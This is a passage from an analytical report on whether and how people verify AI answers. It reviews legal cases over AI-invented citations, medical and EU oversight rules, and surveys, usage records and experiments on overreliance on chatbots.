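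The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction.

Some of the remaining errors may also be harder to find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A decline in invented cases doesn't show that these errors are declining too.

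### People without a lawyer

By Vaquill's count, people without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in the database, or 59%. In federal civil cases, the same rule applies to them as to lawyers. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The words "under the circumstances" allow a court to expect less of a self-represented tenant than of a law firm, and judges have applied them very differently.

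In the 2024 Missouri case *Kruse v. Karlen*, a man without a lawyer appealed against a judgment in favour of his former employee. Only two of the 24 cases cited in his brief were genuine. He said he had paid an online consultant, who he believed was a California lawyer, to prepare it. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the employee's legal costs. Later that year, a Colorado appeals court found eight invented cases in the brief of Alim Al-Hamim, a tenant who was suing over his apartment. He admitted using AI and apologised. The court imposed no penalty, but warned that it might penalise lawyers and people representing themselves in future cases.

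In a British trade mark appeal, both sides cited cases badly. Dr Soufian, who represented his own side, had used ChatGPT, which attributed invented quotations to real cases and misdescribed others. His opponent's trade mark attorney had cited three real cases but could not show where they supported his argument. The official who heard the appeal held that people without lawyers have the same duty not to present fabricated authorities. He also held that they get "much greater latitude" in how they run their case and should not suffer for honest misunderstandings. Soufian lost, but the official refused to award costs to the winning side because of its attorney's conduct, as Tumbridge and colleagues report.

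There is a good argument for applying one rule to every filing. An invented case costs the opponent just as much to investigate whoever filed it, and the opponent may have no lawyer either. The check that catches it is now free. CourtListener, a website run by the non-profit Free Law Project, finds the decision behind a citation, and its collection covers more than 18 million citations. But finding a case is only the easiest of the checks that Hicks describes:

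| Error in the filing | What catches it | Can someone without a lawyer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free online search | Yes, in a minute or so |
| The case doesn't support the point | Reading the decision carefully | Sometimes, with time and some skill |
| A later court overturned the case | A commercial database that tracks this | Usually only with a paid subscription |
| The argument harms the person making it | A lawyer who knows the case | No |

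Under a fair rule based on the table, courts could expect everyone to confirm that a case exists, and could make a self-represented person pay for the trouble if he doesn't. Punishing him for misreading a genuine decision would amount to punishing him for not being able to afford a lawyer. Expecting him to confirm that a case exists is fair only if he knows that AI can invent cases and knows about the search tool. The British official wanted the trade mark registry to give a warning clear enough to reach "even the most nervous litigant". A warning printed on the filing form, with a link to the search page, would be more useful than a general notice under a chatbot, because it would show people what to check and how.

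### Clinicians and independent review

American regulation of medical software also relies on a trained person to judge the software's advice before it affects patients. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review before a company sells it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, who usually can't do such a review.

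The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how its logic works and how they tested it. The software should also show the clinician which facts about the patient led to the recommendation and whether any were missing. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

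Under this arrangement the clinician's review replaces the regulator's, but the law requires only that the software make a review possible. No one has to show that clinicians carry it out. If they don't, a recommendation may reach the patient without either review.

The FDA excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption because a clinician would have no time to review its reasoning. Ordinary practice is rushed as well. Suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day, the software makes three recommendations for each patient, and properly reviewing each recommendation takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take two hours a day. She will probably review the ones that surprise her and accept the rest, so she would miss an error that looked plausible.

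Older, simpler software gives some reason for concern. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. But the figures suggest that people who receive too many prompts stop considering each one.

A clinician can check a language model's recommendation by opening the guideline behind it, but not by reading only the model's explanation of how it weighed the patient's symptoms, because that explanation is part of the same answer. Her hospital could make her task manageable by comparing a sample of the tool's recommendations with patients' records, as Formal Opinion 512 suggests for contracts. She could then concentrate on whether the advice fits her patient, which the hospital can't judge from a sample.

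### What mock jurors expect of radiologists

If a patient sues, American jurors may have to decide whether the clinician took enough care. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI changes that judgement in a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 American adults to read a short account of a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the account included about AI, and then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who thought not, and so sided with the patient:

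| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed the radiologist most when he had overruled a correct AI warning. They seem to have treated the AI's finding as a warning sign. When the AI agreed with him, he was blamed about as much as when he used no AI, and the small differences could easily be chance. Error rates changed opinions a good deal in the brain-bleed case and less in the cancer case.

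A later experiment by the same group bears more directly on checking. Participants again read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When he had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, about 75% sided with the patient. When he had first read the scan alone and then looked again with the AI's result, 53% still sided with the patient. The outcome was the same in both versions, so people seem to give some credit for an independent look.

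Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer found a different pattern in a 2021 experiment about drug doses with 2,000 American adults. A physician who followed AI advice to give standard care was less exposed to blame than one who rejected it. A physician who rejected AI advice to give an unusual dose, and gave the standard one instead, got no similar protection. Taken with the radiology results, this suggests that the public expects clinicians to have a good reason for disagreeing with AI, rather than simply to be sceptical of it.

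These people read brief descriptions and answered alone, without hearing witnesses or debating with other jurors. They also knew that the patient had been harmed, which makes a missed diagnosis look more obvious than it was. Real verdicts could differ. But if radiologists expect jurors to think this way, their safest course is to act on every alarm, including false ones, and patients would undergo unnecessary tests. Giving jurors the error rate would reduce this pressure, and the company that makes the AI is usually best able to supply it.

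### Human overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides the work of checking between provider and deployer. Its strictest duties cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit or public benefits, but not an office worker's use of a chatbot to draft emails.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, its overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard that output or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified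 it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices.

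The Act comes closer than the American device exemption to requiring a real check, because a deployer would be in breach if its overseer lacked training or authority. But it sets no minimum time for a review. A recruiter who has to approve 300 rankings in four hours gets 48 seconds for each, hardly enough to open an applicant's CV, and a regulator could reasonably say that she lacks the necessary support. Fines for breaking these articles can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and they fall on the provider or the deployer, not the recruiter.

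## Surveys and records of how often people check

In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the House of Lords took into account that about 90% of home buyers did not get their own survey. A judge looking for a similar figure for AI answers would find estimates that vary widely. Most people say they check at least sometimes, but records of what they click and type contain few signs of checking. People probably overstate how often they check, but surveys and records also measure different things.

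### What people say about checking chatbots

The most detailed recent survey appears in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). In May 2025 the polling firm YouGov questioned 1,000 American adults who used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a month. It asked how often they took each of seven steps "to verify the accuracy of a response": looking online, reading the AI's sources, comparing several chatbots, seeing what other people had said online, talking to a friend or colleague, talking to an expert, and asking the AI how confident it was.

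Of the 1,000 people surveyed, 947 said they checked some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. The question itself probably explains much of why so few chose "never" or "always". A person who looks up every answer but never consults an expert may not count as "always", and one who once asked a friend doesn't count as "never". The middle group therefore includes both people who check every answer about money and people who have looked up a single fact. The survey shows that nearly all regular users have checked something, but not how often they check.

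The most common steps were looking online, reading the sources and seeing what others had said. People were least likely to compare chatbots or ask the AI for a confidence rating, which would not count as a check in the sense used here. When people were asked why they check and could pick several reasons, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on, and 39.8% were testing the AI. Only 38.9% chose high stakes, although stakes matter most in deciding whether a check is worth making.

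Respondents also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41. "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise", which is close to Reid's view of human testimony, averaged 3.10. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that they didn't know how to check. About 81% had noticed a false answer in the previous 30 days, and 95% felt at least somewhat able to judge accuracy. Respondents could report only the errors they had noticed, so neither figure measures how many they missed.

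Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found much higher rates of constant checking. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Many questions were open-ended, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Among the people who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter described checking more when an error would have worse consequences. One said she was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when she knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical.

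These percentages can't be generalized to the public because the researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. They also counted comparing an answer with what one already knows as verification. Some participants said they always verified the output, then admitted relying uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries. They may not have thought a summary could be wrong.

Two company surveys from April 2026 fall between these extremes. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports a marketing firm's survey of 2,127 American adults, in which 17.4% of AI users said they always verified AI information and about 12% rarely or never did. In a survey by the security software company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% checked chatbot answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. About nine in ten of F-Secure's respondents said checking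 was mostly or fully their own responsibility. Evidently, many of them rarely or never do the checking they consider their responsibility.

### What people say about checking at work

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, run for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In the part about work, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

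In their summary for Australia, where the figure was 57%, the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) give the item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". People could say yes to that whether they skipped one check last year or have never checked anything. The 66% therefore doesn't conflict with the 947 in 1,000 Americans who sometimes check, since the same person can belong to both groups.

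Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) describes a later survey of over 1,000 employed Americans, run by a company that makes an AI résumé builder. In that survey, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. Reviewing is a looser word than checking. A manager who rereads an AI-written email for its tone has reviewed it, but hasn't compared anything in it with outside evidence.

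### What people say about following links

Several surveys deal only with the links in an answer. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in their search results said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

In the institute's 2026 *Digital News Report*, 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to the original sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's figure is 4% because it covers all respondents in 27 markets, and only about 10% of them get news from a chatbot in a given week. Using the 4% figure to describe chatbot users understates the share who click through by a factor of ten. Only 44% of those who click through say they do it to verify facts, so many of them are not checking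 the answer.

In Britain, the polling company Ipsos ran a nationally representative study for the publishers' trade body, the AOP. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. These figures measure only whether people said they would click links to media sites, so a parent who would open only the health service's page might answer no. The AOP has an interest in the result because publishers lose income when readers don't click. Reeves's article, from July 2026, gives neither the sample size nor the dates of the survey.

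### The claim that 92% never check

A more dramatic figure, that 92% of AI users never check facts, circulates online. AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), which promotes a quiz, attributes it to an unnamed "2025 report". The website AI Apps for Authors credits the business magazine *Inc.* for a similar claim. The figure probably comes from a survey by the trend-tracking company Exploding Topics, described in full in Martin's *The AI Trust Gap* (2025). *Fallacies* (2025), a student's critique of an article with the 92% in its headline, repeats other numbers from that article, and they match the survey's.

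The company asked 1,027 American web users how often they followed the links in Google's AI Overviews. Of these, 7.71% said always, 10.97% said usually, and more than 40% said rarely or never. The headline figure of 92% is everyone who didn't answer "always", so it counts people who usually or sometimes follow the links as not checking. The question also didn't cover chatbots or ways of checking other than clicking the links.

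Even the 8% is doubtful, because some respondents seem to have chosen the strongest option each time. Among people who said they always followed the links, 63% also said they always trusted the summaries, compared with 2% of those who never followed them. Checking may have reassured them, but that would not explain why people who always trusted the summaries were also about twice as likely as average to worry "a lot" about AI's effect on the environment. The 92% figure is too unreliable to use.

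The Melbourne and KPMG figure has also been cited inaccurately. Ryser and colleagues give it as the share of employees who trust AI output without checking it, which implies that these employees generally do this, when the figure shows only that they have done it.

The table shows how far the results depend on the question:

| Survey | What it asked about | Most frequent checkers | Least frequent checkers |
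|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Seven ways of verifying a chatbot's response | 1.4% always | 3.9% never |
| Ryser and colleagues | Verifying output, partly in people's own words | 38% always | 11% never |
| National Law Review | Verifying AI information | 17.4% always | About 12% rarely or never |
| F-Secure | Checking chatbot answers | 29.9% regularly | 35.5% rarely or never |
| Reuters Institute | Clicking links in AI search answers | 33% always or often | 28% rarely or never |
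| Martin | Following links in AI Overviews | 7.7% always | More than 40% rarely or never |

### What people type back to a chatbot

Records don't depend on people describing their own behavior accurately. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied two large collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025. One contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share with researchers.

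Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs. An AI model labelled the user's reply in each pair, using the recent conversation as context. Suppose a chatbot has said that an official notice sets Friday as the deadline for applications. The study counts the user as checking if she asks where the notice says that, as challenging if she objects that the notice says Monday, and as accepting if she goes on to ask which documents to send. The researchers set aside pairs in which the answer made no checkable claim or the reply was unrelated or too vague to interpret. Of the remaining 368,644 pairs, 28.7% contained a check or a challenge.

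One person reviewed 200 replies that the model had labelled as checking and 200 that it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed, so the true share could be higher.

The 28.7% is not a rate of checking in the sense used here. The study's label includes users who only type "Are you sure?", which brings in no outside evidence. A challenge is better evidence of a check, because the user has found a different answer somewhere, if only in her own memory. The figure also leaves out a lot of real checking. The records contain no clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up the deadline, found that it was right and carried on counts as accepting. The study also could not include answers that got no reply. These often include the last answer in a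 conversation, which the user may go away to act on or look up.

The study is more informative about what the answers gave users to check. While 31.9% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small audit, the software that found these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. Some links were probably also missing from the records, since about 40% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording had no link or source attached. Even so, many users apparently read that experts agreed without learning which experts. To check such a claim, they would have to find the evidence themselves, which takes much longer than opening a page.

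Checks and challenges were also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, the user questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information, and 5.2% of those about writing. The technical figure is probably the highest because faulty code often fails as soon as the user runs it, whereas a wrong date in a finished paragraph may never be noticed.

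### What people click and look at

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google objected that the sample of searches was unrepresentative.

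Reports of the study often misstate the 1%. Particle's *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*, for example, gives it as the share of users who click, but it is a share of searches. Eighteen percent of the 68,879 searches is about 12,400, or nearly 14 per participant, and 1% of those is about 124 clicks. If each click came from a different person, nearly 14% of the participants followed a source at least once that month. If a few people made most of the clicks, the share was much lower. Google argued in Munich that users can follow the links and compare, but in either case they very rarely do.

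The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't by itself prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google may show them for questions that need less reading. A randomised trial is better evidence. MediaCat's *Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* reports that Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen gave 1,000 people a browser extension that either left the summaries in place or removed them. The summaries cut clicks to outside websites from the ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%. Not all the lost clicks were checks, because before AI Overviews people opened pages mainly to find an answer, and saw who had written it in the process.

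In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and judge whether they were accurate, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. If the click rate is a share of references, the students opened about one page per ChatGPT answer, since those answers averaged 9.5 references each. If it is a share of answers, they opened a page for about one answer in eight.

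Twelve students are too few to compare the nine systems reliably. It is more interesting that the students seldom opened a source, even though they had been told to judge accuracy. They usually said they were satisfied, even with systems whose references were poor. However, being wrong about why leaves change colour had no consequences for them, and some may already have known the answer.

Eye-tracking detects reading even when people don't click. In late 2025, Allawati, McKay and colleagues had 36 people in Melbourne complete ten search tasks on imitation Google pages that showed an AI Overview above ten ordinary results (*An Eye Tracking Study*, 2026). Participants looked at the Overview for an average of 27 seconds and at the ordinary results for 15, although the results contained nearly three times as many words.

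The researchers removed the source links from the Overviews because they interfered with the equipment, so the study can't show whether people would have used them. One participant complained that the AI did not cite its source. The researchers also avoided health and politics, where people might have taken more care. The 15 seconds spent on ordinary results may include some checking, because a reader can compare a date in the summary with the text under a search result without opening the page. Eight participants mentioned needing to check AI summaries, and one described using the ordinary results to confirm what the Overview had told her.

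### Why surveys and records differ

No study here compares what people say about checking with what the same people do, so it is uncertain how much they exaggerate, but a rough calculation suggests that they do. If the 33% in the Reuters Institute survey who said they "always or often" click links did so for only a quarter of the summaries they saw, and everyone else never clicked, people would follow a link from about 8% of summaries. That is eight times the 1% that Pew recorded. Some of the gap may come from faulty memory, because Pew's participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the pages with summaries, and people answering a survey may not remember which part of the page they clicked.

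Surveys usually count people, while records count answers or visits. A person might read 20 AI answers in a day and ring a pharmacist about the only one that concerns a medicine dose. She could truthfully tell a survey that she checks what matters, but a perfect record of her day would show a checking rate of 5%.

Her phone call would not appear in any of these records. Of the seven steps in Warren and colleagues' survey, Pew's count of clicks covers roughly one, and Biswas and Lin's conversations would show little beyond a request for the AI's confidence rating. In the National Law Review survey, 72% of AI users said they turned to Google to check an answer. If someone does this after using ChatGPT, the search does not appear in the ChatGPT conversation. They may also stop at an AI Overview at the top of the results, in which case they have compared one AI's answer with another's.

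Finally, many answers are not worth checking. Under the assumptions used earlier, a three-minute check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $56. In the YouGov survey, half the users had recently used a chatbot for research or recommendations, but 39% had used one for writing or editing and 35% for ideas, which may not involve any fact that someone will act on. Some users also don't believe the answer. Reeves reports that about a third of users in the Ipsos study would not click through if they completely distrusted the source. People who discard an answer don't need to check it, because they aren't relying on it.

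A low overall rate of checking is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. A low rate for answers about medicines, contracts or tax would be stronger evidence, but none of these records sorts answers by what the user stood to lose. They do show that a provider can't assume its readers will catch its mistakes. If a summary had 100,000 readers and a 1% click rate, about 1,000 of them would go to a source, and most of the other 99,000 would believe or ignore the summary.

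### Who checks less

The evidence on age is mixed. Reeves reports that about a fifth of people aged 25 to 35 said they would definitely need to click a media link, compared with 15% of those aged 18 to 24 and 8% of those over 55. Younger people were also more likely to click in the six countries the Reuters Institute studied. But in Martin's American survey, people aged 30 to 44 followed links least often and trusted the summaries most, while those over 60 trusted them least.

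Experience may explain some of this. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that younger adults were far more likely to see such summaries often. An older person who rarely sees them may have had little reason to make a habit of opening their links, or may scroll past them.

Education is harder to judge because these surveys cover whether educated people use AI much more than whether they check it. The nearest substitute is income. In Martin's survey, 14% of people with household incomes between $10,000 and $99,999 always or usually followed the links, compared with 42% of those with incomes of $200,000 or more. The sample of about 1,000 must have included few high earners, and some of them may be the respondents who chose the strongest option throughout. If the difference is real, the people who follow links least are also the least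 able to afford a professional's opinion.

Knowing a subject can lead people to check less or more. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants checked more when they knew little about a topic. Others said they checked when an answer seemed odd, which takes some knowledge to notice. The few who explained why they never checked mostly seemed not to know how the tool worked, such as one who had thought ChatGPT was reputable.

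People who use AI more often seem to check less. In the Ipsos study, about a quarter of those who used Google's AI Mode once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. In the National Law Review survey, 14% of daily users always verified, compared with 17.4% of all users. The second difference is small, and daily users may ask about more trivial things or may have learned which questions their tool handles well.

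## Experiments on when people check

Researchers can tell from records of clicks and conversations how seldom people check, but rarely whether the unchecked answers were wrong. To find out, experimenters give people questions and an AI assistant, deliberately make some of its answers wrong, and record who looks elsewhere and which wrong answers people accept. If they also randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant, they can measure the effect of a link, a warning or a friendly tone.

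A person may leave a wrong answer unchecked because she sees no sign that it needs checking, doesn't think checking is worth the effort, or couldn't check it properly. How much she is to blame depends on the reason. A pupil who has no reason to doubt the word "orbits" has done little wrong, and neither has a parent who reads every cited page and still doesn't know whether to keep her child awake. Someone who suspects that a date in a contract is wrong but can't be bothered to look it up is much easier to blame. Experiments can partly separate these reasons, since a reward makes checking more worthwhile and a warning may alert people that a check is needed, but neither gives them knowledge they lack.

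### A search button beside the chatbot

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people still over-rely on a chatbot when a search engine is one click away. Each of 199 people recruited online answered six multiple-choice questions, and a chatbot's answer appeared with each one. For every participant, three of the six chatbot answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress that hunted in Nepal and India, and the planted error was the malaria mosquito. A button below the chatbot opened Google's results, and participants could use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

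Participants opened an ordinary web page for about 55% of the questions. Of the 199 participants, 82 did so for all six questions, 63 for none and 54 for some. They were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The odds that a participant chose the right answer were nearly eight times higher when the chatbot had given it.

Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. Participants whose trust was 1.15 points above average on a seven-point scale had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary web page. But the researchers measured trust only after the six questions, so some participants may have lost trust because their searches had exposed an error. People were also more likely to open a page if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. That belief made them reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

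Opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher, so a participant who checked there would have found support for the chatbot's mistake. Someone looking up a museum's opening hours would seldom have this problem.

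The experiment shows that people still over-rely on AI when they can easily search, but not how much worse the overreliance would be without search, because every participant had a search button. A 2024 experiment on medical questions by Sunnie Kim and other researchers gives a partial answer. According to Yazan and colleagues, people who searched the web agreed with the AI less blindly and scored better, but people with access to the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

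Participants who often turned to other AI tools were more accurate than those who didn't. Yazan and colleagues suggest that consulting a second AI could be useful for verifying the first. But participants did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, so the difference in accuracy may come from the kind of person who consults other AI tools.

Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from links in the chatbot's answers. Participants who checked ran their own search nearly every time, so counting clicks on the chatbot's links would have missed almost all of this checking.

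Half the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to "dive in" further. This warm style had no measurable effect on checking. When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. The researchers stress this result, but the effect was almost as large for correct answers, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. The warm style may simply make people more likely to agree, whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Participants who used the warm version did not give measurably fewer right answers, partly because someone who rejected the chatbot's error could still pick another wrong option.

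### Answers that give no reason for doubt

Other features of an answer can make a check seem unnecessary. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions and one response to each from an invented assistant called Theta. Four of the responses were wrong. Half came with a paragraph of explanation, and half with three links to real and mostly accurate web pages. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

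| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong unaided. Some participants therefore already held the mistaken belief that Theta confirmed. The comparisons between rows are more informative. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources modestly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

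Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction that could have revealed the error. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

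Those participants had a warning sign in front of them, and about seven in ten accepted the answer anyway. So people can be at fault for not noticing an error. Courts that apply the stricter test of reasonable reliance could say that a careful person would have compared the two numbers. When the explanation was consistent, readers had nothing on the page to alert them, so it would be harder to blame them.

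A general notice is meant to alert readers when the answer itself gives no sign of trouble. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*. They showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections. The answers varied in accuracy, topic, cited sources, and whether they carried a notice advising readers to verify. Participants said which answers they would verify.

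Neither the notices nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People mostly chose to verify when they already doubted the answer. The researchers warn that cues meant to encourage checking may make readers less critical, although their clearest evidence for this concerns credible sources.

The experiment measured intentions, not actual checks. But people tend to say they check more than they do, so a notice that fails to raise even their intentions is unlikely to change their behaviour much. It could still have an indirect effect by lowering trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people who trusted AI search more spent less time evaluating its results. Knor and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the standing notice under a chatbot lowers trust enough to make people check. In the Georgia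 case, Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings and had also caught it giving false answers, and the German results suggest that his own experience would have made more difference than the warnings.

### Effort and reward

Some people realize that an answer could be wrong and still decide it isn't worth checking. In an influential paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer, or of working it out themselves, against what they would gain. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier. In their tests with maze puzzles and a simulated AI, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made a hard maze easy to check, or when a correct solution earned a larger bonus.

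Kim and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. People accepted fewer errors when an explanation contradicted itself, so that checking took almost no effort, than when it was consistent and gave them nothing to check against. Participants spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. At their average pay of $14.70 an hour, the extra minute was worth about 25 cents, and a right answer earned nothing extra, so it isn't surprising that 189 of the 308 never opened a source.

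When participants opened a source, they still accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 76% when they left the sources closed. These brief checks therefore caught at most 37% of the errors, far below the 90% assumed in the earlier example of the checking rule. If real checks are no better, a three-minute check is worth making only for losses well above $56.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, directly examined the effect of reward. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people worked on seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong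 one to others. They needed only arithmetic to check its answers.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when its answers were wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

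Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer in place of their own reasoning. The 79.8% figure overstates the effect, because some participants would have given the wrong answer anyway. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, and the chatbot made the same errors that people tend to make alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles, so the drop on those puzzles was probably around 27 percentage points.

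In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither the money nor the feedback. They also followed good advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from each. Much of it may have come from the feedback, which revealed how often the chatbot was wrong. People who ask a chatbot about a lease or a headache rarely get that information.

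Even these participants did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles without it and 45.5% of those it got wrong. By this comparison, about 36 in every 100 answers to the puzzles it got wrong would have been wrong without any AI, and the chatbot's errors added another 19. A lack of skill or reward doesn't explain those 19 very well, because the participants could have solved the puzzles and had a reason to, but they seem not to have noticed that they needed to.

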